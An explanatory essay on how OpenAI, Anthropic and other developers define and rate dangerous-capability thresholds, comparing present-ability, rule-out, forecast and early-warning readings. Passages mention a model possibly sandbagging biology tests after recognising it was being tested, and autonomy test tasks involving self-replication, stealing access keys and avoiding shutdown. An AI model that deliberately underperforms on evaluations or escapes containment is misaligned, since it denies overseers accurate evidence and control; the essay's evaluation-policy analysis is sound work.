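# Do AI Capability Thresholds Describe Present Abilities or Forecast Near-Term Risk?

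## What a capability threshold is and what a rating can mean

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer describes the abilities that would make its models dangerous and commits to protections for models that have them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers only "severe harm", meaning a disaster that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in the framework, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. A rating is the developer's decision that a model has reached a threshold or will be treated as if it had. It is often unclear whether a rating describes what a model can do today or what it, or a later model, may soon be able to do.

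The practice is only a few years old. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it proposed the idea in 2023. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its policy that September. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks. By December 2025, METR had compared twelve frameworks, nine of which used capability thresholds.

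### Why developers set thresholds on capability

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, discusses alternatives to capability thresholds. One is a compute threshold, which limits the computing power used to train a model. It is easy to understand and check, and more computation has so far tended to produce more capable models. But better algorithms now let developers build a dangerous system with less computation than people once thought necessary, so a fixed limit can miss small harmful models and include large harmless ones. The Forum would use such a limit as a first filter at most.

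A risk threshold, at the other extreme, caps the probability of a given amount of harm, much as aviation regulators cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Regulators can set that cap because they have data on aircraft and understand how aircraft fail. Nobody has a comparable record for advanced AI. Capability thresholds became the most common kind because a capability, such as being able to explain how to make a lethal pathogen, is more directly related to harm than a count of computations and easier to measure than the odds of an epidemic. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that capability thresholds can fail to account for how people will use a system after its release.

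The compromise also makes ratings harder to determine. A developer can check its own training records to see whether the computation used to train a model exceeds a limit. But it has to infer the model's abilities from tests, and two careful people can draw different conclusions from the same results.

### From a test to a safeguard

For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novices" (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject), enough to let them create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means that the assistance is compared with what the same person could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not qualify. The higher threshold, Critical, requires a model to help an expert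 develop a highly dangerous new threat, or to carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but its ratings that summer still used these levels.

OpenAI decides on safeguards in stages. Before a release, staff run automated tests, and for each test they set in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee can use the scores and its own judgment to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or it can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or sessions with outside experts. If it decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it reviews a report on the planned safeguards and how well they work,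 then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which has the final decision.

The required safeguards for a model rated High in biology include protections against misuse and security controls that make the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal. To prevent misuse, OpenAI can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what people ask of it, or restrict it to trusted users. The misuse protections must be in place before anyone outside the company gets the model.

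The test is the weakest step in this chain. Measuring the threshold directly would mean giving novices the model and seeing whether they made a weapon, so developers use proxy tests instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the usual ones. The easiest is to compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. A more thorough test is to identify a bottleneck, meaning a skill without which the novice would fail, such as laboratory technique, and check whether the model can supply it. The most direct is to have novices work through a simulation of the threat, some with the model and some without, and compare how many succeed.

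Stand-ins can give conflicting evidence. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the tests and safeguards for ChatGPT agent, a model that browses the web and runs code. On 350 questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments, the model beat the average human score of 40%, but so did every older model in the comparison. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than any earlier model but fell short of the median score of 42% among 19 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could speed up graduate students considerably, but that an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgment, because the model got details wrong that could set a semi-experienced person back months. It is hard to tell from these results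 whether the model could give a novice "meaningful" help, and the threshold includes no number that would settle the question.

### Why a score depends on the tester

A score also reflects how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability. This work is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, tools, repeated attempts or training. It also includes scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work through long tasks. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on hacking in 2026, it gave the model web access, debugging tools and up to 64 subagents, which are AI workers that take on parts of a job. The same model will usually do worse if it has to answer the same problem in one pass without tools.

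Fine-tuning changes an existing model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Testers use it to remove a model's habit of refusing dangerous questions, because they could otherwise mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. An attacker who obtained the weights could do the same, and could also train the model on more biology. OpenAI therefore says fine-tuning is a suitable part of testing when it plans to release a model's weights to the public.

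A test's setup can make a model look less capable than it is, as happened by accident during the ChatGPT agent tests. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, was asking the model hard questions about pathogens and molecular biology when the product's behavior apparently changed. The model had been working through long chains of searches, reasoning and code, but now it answered after a single step of about 15 seconds. OpenAI reported that it scored below o3, an older model, on those questions, so anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the newer model knew less.

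Testers cannot try everything, including methods that nobody has yet invented. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time elicitation of a model as a lower bound on what people may later get it to do. If a score is only a lower bound, a score below the test's cutoff does not show that the model is below the capability threshold.

### Two questions behind the word "reached"

When a developer announces that a model "has reached" a threshold, the claim could mean several things. In the narrowest sense, it describes how the model performed in the test, with the particular prompts and scaffolding used. It may instead describe what skilled people could get the same model to do with the best methods available at the time. It may also cover methods that people discover later, which matter most for a model whose weights are public or stolen, because nobody can recall it. In the broadest sense, the claim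 is about successor models. In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected models it had not yet released, "some of the successors" of o3, to reach the High level for biology, according to Fortune (2025).

The announcement also leaves open the standard of proof. A developer may wait for evidence that the model has the ability, or it may treat the threshold as reached until evidence rules the ability out. OpenAI took the second, more cautious approach with ChatGPT agent a month after Heidecke's remark. It treated the launch as High although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together move a model past it even if none looked decisive alone.

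A hypothetical case shows how much a rating depends on these choices. Suppose a developer tests a model called Heron on 100 laboratory problems, and experts have advised that a model scoring 70 could give a novice meaningful help. Heron scores 58. Allowing for chance, the team estimates that Heron's true score with that setup is between 53 and 63. The developer's engineers estimate that the best current prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning would raise the score to between 61 and 73. Earlier models improved further as users found new techniques, which suggests Heron could score between 64 and 82 in a year. The next model, already in training, should score between 75 and 92. In this example, the capability is "shown" if the whole range is at or above 70, and "not ruled out" if at least part of it is.

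| What the claim is about | Estimated score | Reached, if the ability must be shown? | Reached, if it is enough that the ability is not ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test as run | 53–63 | No | No |
| Today's best methods, same model | 61–73 | No | Yes |
| Later methods, same model | 64–82 | No | Yes |
| Successor models | 75–92 | Yes | Yes |

The score of 58 yields four ratings of "reached" and four of "not reached", and the developer has made no error in any of them. In the bottom row, "shown" can mean only that the developer is confident in the forecast, because nobody can demonstrate an ability in a model that does not exist yet.

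### Four readings of a rating

On the *present-ability reading*, a rating means that the model can do the dangerous thing now. This is the plain sense of OpenAI's threshold, which begins "The model can provide". The rating requires proof that the existing model can do it with existing methods. Heron has not reached the threshold on this reading.

On the *rule-out reading*, a rating means that the developer cannot show that the model lacks the ability. Heron reaches the threshold on this reading as soon as the developer takes today's best methods into account. OpenAI's choice of verb often suggests this reading. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it was "treating" all three models as High in biology, including a cheap and fast one called Luna. That wording leaves open whether Luna could really help a novice make a weapon.

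The same threshold can support both readings within a month. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, which involves finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. By September 1, according to *Path to Astra*, the company believed that the model met that level, and it attributed the change to more evidence and further tests.

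On the *forecast reading*, the developer means that it expects the ability soon, in this model or its successors. The lower rows of the table fit this reading. So does a phrase in OpenAI's framework, where OpenAI calls for extreme caution with models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level. OpenAI thus calls for the same caution whether that level has been reached or only predicted.

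The *early-warning reading* is not in the table because it changes where the threshold is set but not what the rating claims. Suppose that Heron's developer wants time to prepare and sets its trigger at 55, below the 70 that the experts thought dangerous. Heron's 58 is now over the trigger on the test as run. That rating requires no forecast, and it is correct even if Heron could not help anyone build a weapon. Google DeepMind's framework includes something similar. Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, mark the point at which a model without protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company applies protections before a model reaches that point. In April 2026 the company added another set, Tracked Capability Levels, to catch less extreme risks sooner.

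## The view that a rating states what the model can do now

OpenAI wrote its capability thresholds in the present tense. Under version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), for example, a model reaches a threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks" for hackers or "is capable of recursively self improving". On the present-ability reading, a rating states only what the model can do now, so a model that will probably gain the ability next spring has not reached the threshold, and neither has one with ambiguous test results.

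This reading is attractive mainly because other people can check a rating and prove it wrong. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical Heron announces that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. An outside laboratory with access to Heron can test novices with and without it on a harmless stand-in task. If both groups do equally well, the developer was probably wrong. If the developer had instead predicted that Heron's successor would have the ability within a year, the laboratory would have to wait a year to check. Even then the answer might be unclear, because the developer could have changed its training plans, perhaps in response to its own forecast.

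Ratings of present ability also let people compare models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement while GPT-6.2 Sol, which shares its system card, did not. From this, a customer or regulator can learn something about how the two models differ. OpenAI earlier treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biology, which does not distinguish the strongest of them from the cheap and fast Luna. The company also uses fixed baselines, so a model released in 2027 faces the same bar as one released in 2025. The baseline for biology is the tools available in 2021, and the baseline for self-improvement is the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024.

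One of OpenAI's rules depends on such comparisons. The company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without similar protections, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. OpenAI can run tests on a model the rival has released, but not on its plans for future models.

False alarms have serious consequences under the framework. If a model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level, the company has to halt further development. The misuse protections that come with a High rating in biology can delay a release and hinder legitimate users. Before the launch of Astra, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. That may be justified if the model can break into well-protected systems, but if it cannot do so yet, defenders lose a useful tool and get little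 in return. A company that announces a dangerous ability several times before one appears will also find it harder to get staff, customers and governments to act on the next announcement.

A developer can more easily skew a forecast than a test of present ability, because a forecast rests on assumptions about how fast the next model will improve and how much users will learn to get out of it. A company can assume slow progress if it is in a hurry to release, or fast progress if it wants to impress investors. Developers can also skew a test of present ability by giving the model few attempts or poor tools, but an outsider can expose this immediately by getting the same model to do more, unless the developer keeps the model to itself. Nobody can show that a forecast was wrong until its date has passed.

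### How OpenAI measures present ability

OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that it thinks it can measure. Its four other criteria are that there is a plausible route to harm, that the harm would be severe, that people could not already cause it with existing tools, and that it would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas met all five criteria in 2025: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put some other abilities on a research list, including long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. It studies these abilities but has set no High or Critical level for them, in part because some need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously.

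In the areas it rates, OpenAI tries to estimate what an attacker could get the model to do. It starts from a threat model, a description of who might cause the harm and how. Testers then use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best "presently-available" scaffolds. They don't account for methods that have yet to be invented. Whether they also fine-tune the model depends on what access attackers will have.

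The result therefore describes a model together with a form of access. Suppose the threshold is 70, and Heron scores 64 with good scaffolding and 72 after fine-tuning on laboratory manuals. Heron is then below the threshold as an online service, and above it once the developer publishes the weights and others can fine-tune it. Both findings describe what people can do with Heron today. OpenAI requires a new assessment if a change in how people can use a model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, means its earlier reports no longer apply.

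The automated tests come first. In biology they cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea, through getting materials, to release, and check whether the model can use tools for relevant tasks such as ordering materials online. OpenAI relies on automation partly because of the pace of releases. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that expert studies cannot keep up with every update.

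OpenAI wants these tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that have the dangerous ability, and recall is the share of models with the ability that the test flags. If five of 20 models have the ability and a test flags eight models, including four of those five, its precision is 4/8, or 50%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. If the developer raises the cutoff, the test will flag fewer harmless models but may miss another dangerous one. A developer who takes the present-ability reading will care most about precision, because each rating is then a claim that a particular model has the ability. Nobody can calculate either figure for a real test of bioweapons ability, since nobody knows for certain which models have it.

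OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations, states that certain evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing viruses is unlikely to guide a novice through the work, but one that answers them all might still give useless advice when an experiment goes wrong. Such a test can have high recall and poor precision. To show that a model has the ability, OpenAI needs slower expert studies, which it calls "deep dives".

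The staff put the test results and any doubts about them into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The committee can find that the model has crossed the threshold, ask for a deep dive, or, if the automated tests stayed below their pre-set scores, find that the model has not crossed and recommend no further action. The framework does not limit the committee to these three outcomes, but it describes none for a model that *may* have crossed. As written, the procedure ends with a finding on whether the existing model has crossed the threshold, with further study for doubtful cases. OpenAI has since departed from this by treating models as High without having shown that they are.

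The pre-set scores do not bind the committee, which bases its decision on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That is sensible, because a test can be faulty, as the ChatGPT agent results showed. But it weakens the argument that anyone can check a rating. An outsider who repeats a test and compares the scores may still not know why the committee gave one result more weight than another. OpenAI says it will publish the scope of its tests, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing a model, although it may redact or summarize them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) at least separates the evidence by purpose, with different headings for tests of High biological ability, tests of Critical biological ability, and additional assessments included for information.

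The procedure also assumes that a model does its best in tests. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, would score below its actual ability. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was in a test, and that it did slightly worse on the High-level biology tests. He worries about sandbagging there, though mainly because he worries about it in general. In version 2, OpenAI planned to respond to sandbagging by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or else by using "a conservative upper bound" on what the model could have scored. An upper bound would be a prudent basis for safeguards, but the rating would then describe what the model might be able to do rather than what it can do now.

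Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, as published in February 2025, set a more demanding standard than OpenAI's. Its highest level was for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. A model that gave significant help, but not enough to make the scenario possible, belonged one level lower. OpenAI's High level for biology also requires that the help enable a novice to create a threat, but OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021. The word "uniquely" suggests a comparison with everything an attacker could use now. If so, a second model with the same dangerous skill might not qualify under Meta's standard, because the attacker could already use the first, though both would qualify under OpenAI's.

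### Where the same framework looks ahead

In the introduction to version 2, OpenAI gave a present finding and a forecast in the same paragraph. Its tests had so far shown that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. It expected its systems to be able to create such risks "soon", and gave this as a reason to start designing safeguards.

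Under its rules, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before the committee makes a formal finding. In December 2025, for example, the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk, according to Coulton's Bloomberg news brief *OpenAI* (2025), which also mentions work on defensive cybersecurity. The following February, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

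Forecasts also affect when OpenAI tests. It normally assesses a model before release, but if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk during development, it assesses an earlier version from partway through training. A forecast of Critical capability also calls for additional safeguards during development, because training and internal use could themselves be dangerous at that level. A model good enough at hacking might break out of the systems that contain it, so a test of the finished model could come too late.

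None of this contradicts the view that the rating describes present abilities. OpenAI can reserve the word "reached" for abilities that a model has now, and still use a forecast to decide when its engineers start work. This is probably the most coherent way to read version 2, and it answers the complaint that a developer who rates only present abilities must wait for the danger to arrive before acting. But the rating then leaves out some of what the company knows. A model just below Critical and a model far below it are both "not Critical", although OpenAI would handle them very differently.

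The thresholds for self-improvement are harder to classify. A model reaches Critical in this area if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI gives two indicators of this. The leading indicator is an AI agent that works as a research scientist at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is that the company has already made a generation's worth of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and has kept up that pace for several months.

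The lagging indicator is excellent evidence of present ability, but it takes months to confirm. If "several months" means three, the company would go through about three generations of models before it could confirm the rating, progress that would have taken fifteen months at the 2024 pace. OpenAI says it worries that new abilities and risks could by then be appearing faster than its oversight could handle. The leading indicator avoids this delay because testers can examine a research agent before it has sped anything up. That evidence is about the present, even though it matters because of what the agent would soon cause.

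OpenAI also had lead time in mind when it set the High level for self-improvement. A model reaches this level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework describes this as a sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". By that point, it says, the company should have made significant progress on the safety and security work that Critical will require. A developer can use present evidence to judge whether a model meets the threshold, but much of the threshold's value is as a warning.

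OpenAI gave forecasts a larger role in its first framework, the 2023 beta. It attached the words "or are forecasted to reach" to all three of its main safety rules, which covered security, release and further development. The Preparedness team was to study how dangerous abilities grew as models got larger, and to report monthly to the committee, the company's leadership and the board. OpenAI said it used forecasts because some protections, such as stronger security, take a long time to build.

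In one of the beta's worked examples, OpenAI stops training a model because of a forecast, before any model with the Critical ability exists. The team discovers a much more effective way of prompting and uses it to project that the risk in cybersecurity will become Critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. The committee and the chief executive accept the evidence, and OpenAI stops training that model until it has protections that would bring the risk back down to High.

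| | 2023 beta | Version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What the levels describe | Risk, before and after safeguards | Capability, with a separate judgment on safeguards |
| A model seems headed for High | Strengthen security and restrict release by the time it gets there | Start work on safeguards |
| A model seems headed for Critical | Have protections ready by the time it gets there; in the example, stop training | "Extreme caution" and additional safeguards during development |
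| Regular forecasting | Monthly reports, with early warnings as needed | No section on forecasting |

The first row of the table matters most for what a rating means. In the beta, OpenAI could release a model rated High before safeguards if it was rated Medium after them. In version 2, the rating covers only what the model can do, and the committee decides separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This makes the rating easier to understand as a statement about present ability, but the decision that follows it is now vaguer. One critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards do not give a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

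OpenAI also made the Critical level for cybersecurity easier to demonstrate. In the beta, a model had to develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws "across all software projects", which no set of tests could establish. Version 2 requires such attacks in "many hardened real-world critical systems", so testers can support the rating with successful attacks on particular targets, as OpenAI did when it rated Astra Critical in September 2026. The company kept this definition almost word for word in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

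### How long a finding of "not crossed" lasts

The strongest argument against the present-ability reading is that negative findings may not last. Once someone has shown that a model can do something, the finding stands, but a finding that it cannot may hold only until someone discovers a better method. Suppose that in January Heron's developer cannot get the model past 64 with any known technique, and concludes that it is below the danger mark of 70. In June a researcher works out how to split a laboratory problem among several copies of a model, and Heron scores 71. The January finding was accurate for the methods known then, but anyone who still relies on it in June is mistaken about Heron, even though the model has not changed.

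OpenAI accepts the premise, since it regards the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability. It says that it takes this uncertainty into account, but it doesn't specify a margin, such as adding ten points to a score or setting the cutoff a certain distance below the dangerous level. The committee has to judge how much to allow in each case.

Another rule extends negative findings to derived models. If OpenAI has found that a model is not High, it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for versions it derives from that model, unless it has reason to believe they are significantly more capable. These include fine-tuned or compressed versions and smaller models trained on the original's outputs. This is a reasonable way to save effort, because most such versions are no more dangerous than the original. But if the original finding was too low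 because the testers missed a good method, the mistake carries over to every version derived from that model.

OpenAI's answer is to retest. It says that it monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", and that it will assess an update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. In its summary of version 2, OpenAI added a commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges. This is a good answer in principle. A defender of the present-ability reading can say that every rating should carry a date, like a vehicle inspection, and that old ratings call for new tests, which don't require anyone to predict future methods in advance.

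But "as needed" sets no date or trigger. The 2023 beta was more specific about testing during development. OpenAI planned to test often enough to catch any significant change in ability, including whenever a model's effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. In the beta's cybersecurity example, a new prompting technique led the team to change its assessment. The same kind of discovery would overturn a finding about Heron.

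The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* fills part of the gap. When OpenAI decides under that framework that a model's risks are acceptable, it must record its justification and reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI is also to consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and it must revise a report if further training changes what a model can do.

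These reviews are much more useful for a model that OpenAI runs on its own computers than for one whose weights it has released. If a new technique makes a model it runs more dangerous, OpenAI can add monitoring, restrict access or withdraw the model. For a model with released weights, OpenAI can allow for later techniques only when deciding whether to release it.

For online models, recorded conditions are more useful if they are specific enough to show when to test again. A note that the finding may change "if elicitation improves" would be true of every model and give nobody a reason to act. If Heron's developer had written in January that its conclusion assumed one copy of the model working alone, its staff would have known in June that they had to test again.

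## The view that a threshold should trip before the danger arrives

Even when a developer retests promptly, the result can come too late. If Heron's developer finds in June that the model has passed the dangerous level of capability, the model may have passed it weeks earlier, and the developer still has to build the protections. On the early-warning reading, a developer avoids this by setting the threshold for action some way below the dangerous level.

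The argument for this view is that developers can be slow to notice danger and respond to it. They test at intervals, so a model can become dangerous between tests. Safeguards can take far longer to build than the time between tests. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) guessed that keeping states from stealing a much more capable model would probably take new security research and "multiple years of advance planning". Security added later also can't protect weights that are already stolen or public, so a developer needs strong security before it has a dangerous model.

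A developer can estimate the margin it needs by adding up these delays. Suppose the danger mark is 70 and the developer's models gain 1.5 points a month. It tests every three months, takes a month to analyze the results and needs four months to build safeguards. Scores could rise by 12 points in those eight months. If the developer allows 3 more points for methods that outsiders discover, it needs a margin of 15 points and should act at 55.

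A company can use a smaller margin if it is willing to stop training as soon as a model reaches the threshold. The margin then has to cover only the first four months and the outsiders' methods, which together come to 9 points, so the threshold rises to 61. If the company keeps training after a model reaches 61, that margin is too small.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a limited ability to act on its own. The company promised to have stronger security before it trained such a model, and stronger protections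 against misuse before it deployed one.

The definition of level 3 already covered more than what the model could do as tested. It included anything the model could do after fine-tuning, better scaffolding or other further work that cost less than 1% as much as its training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that means less than $1 million of improvements.

Anthropic then added a safety margin by designing its tests to trigger at "slightly lower capability levels than those we are concerned about". It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, so a test should trip when a model has a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. The company also promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

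Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the test is set to trip at 100. In the worst case, the developer tests the model at 99 units and it falls just short of tripping the test. The next test is due at four times that amount, 396 units, and the model trips it. Its effective compute can still grow by about half before it reaches 600, so the developer can keep training while staff finish the tests.

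The warning time this gives depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows tenfold a year, a sixfold increase takes log 6 ÷ log 10, or 0.78 of a year, a little over nine months. That rate is close to the historical one. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computation used for leading models grew 4.2-fold a year and that better algorithms added a further 2.8-fold, or about twelvefold together. Anthropic also informally estimated that improvements made after the main training added threefold a year, bringing the total to about 35-fold. It treated growth of about 1,000-fold in a year as a sign that AI was dramatically speeding up AI development.

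| Growth in effective compute per year | Time to use up a sixfold buffer | Time between fourfold tests | Time left after a model just escapes one test and trips the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9.3 months | 7.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 35-fold | 6.0 months | 4.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 1,000-fold | 3.1 months | 2.4 months | 0.7 months |

A team that needs a month to run and interpret its tests would finish in time in the first two rows but not in the third, so the same buffer protects a developer less as progress speeds up. Anthropic allowed for this by suggesting that higher safety levels might require a larger buffer or a test after every twofold increase.

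If a test tripped and the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would switch it on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and study the model. If the model was close to the danger line, the pause would last until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed it, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. If Anthropic found that the test had tripped too early, with more than a sixfold margin to spare, it could write a new test and carry on. That is reasonable, because a test can be badly designed, but a company in a hurry could use the same excuse every time a test tripped. Anthropic guarded against this by requiring its board to approve the change.

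### How the buffer worked in practice

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 2 and reviewed how well it had followed version 1. In the review, which is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its tests in one unnamed domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". It had relied on observation and rough estimates because its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said it might need quantitative predictions in the future.

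Effective compute is difficult to convert into a test score. Suppose that near the danger mark of 70, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 points to the score of Heron's successors. A sixfold increase adds about 16 points, so the test should trip at 54. If each tenfold increase adds 40 points, a sixfold increase adds about 31, and the test should trip at 39. A developer whose best model so far scores 35 may be unable to tell which figure is right. If the ability arrives suddenly, even a low threshold may give no warning.

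Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Weak elicitation makes the buffer smaller than it appears, because the model is closer to the danger than its score suggests. Anthropic believed the risk of a large error was low.

Anthropic's latest round of tests had also finished three days late. The company responded by extending the interval for improvements made after training from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. Better tests may be worth the longer wait, but models can improve more between them. At the company's informal estimate of threefold growth a year, such improvements amount to about 1.3-fold in three months and 1.7-fold in six. A model just short of both a fourfold increase from training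 and the six-month limit could therefore have advanced 6.9-fold since its last full test, which is more than the old buffer. With the three-month limit, the figure would have been 5.3-fold.

By then, Anthropic had dropped the sixfold figure. It explained in version 2 that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer a model needed.

### Margins by judgment

Under Version 2, staff had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold, meaning that it was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". By "widely accessible", Anthropic meant techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without secret information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. Anthropic included this margin because customers might modify the model with its fine-tuning products, or someone might steal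 the model in the months after the test.

The assessors also had to forecast informally how much the results would rise with further training and elicitation before the next full round. If a model was just below a threshold, the staff member in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase. If the assessors could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as though it had crossed, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

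These rules let assessors consider more than the sixfold buffer did, including who might attack, what tools they have and how quickly a particular ability is improving. But an outsider can no longer compare the company's tests with a published figure. In 2024, Anthropic could identify a specific failure because it had promised a specific margin. Showing that a model was not "sufficiently far" from a threshold would be much harder. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy again, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

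### The dispute over the autonomy test

The 2023 policy also led to an argument about whether one of its tests detected the danger itself or only gave early warning of it. The test was meant to show whether a model was starting to be able to survive on its own by gathering resources, copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Anthropic listed five example tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's online service to steal customers' access keys, and another was to write a program that spread itself to poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the test if it passed at least half of the tasks.

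In the main text, Anthropic defined a level 3 model as one with early signs of this ability, "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate" on the tasks. Taken literally, this meant that a model that passed half the tasks was at level 3 and needed the stronger safeguards. But in the appendix, Anthropic described the tasks as "simpler precursors" to the real ability and said it had chosen "a conservative 50% threshold to implement the 'safety buffer'". By that account, a model that passed half was still below level 3, and Anthropic could study it further and perhaps conclude that it did not need the safeguards yet.

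By May 2024, Anthropic was calling the score a "yellow line". When readers on the forum LessWrong asked about the term under the post *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, an Anthropic employee explained that a model that passed a "red line" test needed the next level of safeguards. Yellow-line tests were easier versions, designed so that any model that failed them would also fail the red-line test. For example, testers could leave out the step in which the model registers a misspelled web address. If a model passed a yellow-line test, Anthropic had to pause until it had better safeguards or new tests showing that the model was below the red line. The employee added that the red lines were themselves a sixfold buffer before the real danger, so the yellow line was further from the danger than either passage in the policy suggested.

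A critic accused Anthropic of quietly turning a binding threshold into a mere warning, and argued that it should have amended the policy first. Another Anthropic employee replied that only the terminology had changed. The critic withdrew the charge in October 2024, accepting that the policy was ambiguous and had not clearly made the commitment. Claude 3, the model then under discussion, had not reached the score, so the outcome was the same under either reading.

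The appendix probably reflects what Anthropic meant, because the scoring rule makes little sense as a definition of danger. If a model succeeds on only 10% of its tries at each of the five tasks, and the tries are independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries at a given task. That gives it a 77% chance of passing at least three of the five, which is enough to trip the test. Anthropic justified the rule by saying that developers could easily improve such a model.

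But five tasks are too few for a reliable warning. A model that could pass 60% of all suitable tasks would still pass two or fewer of a random five about 32% of the time, and the test would not trip. In version 2, Anthropic turned the autonomy threshold into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation, after concluding that abilities at this level did not require level 3 safeguards after all.

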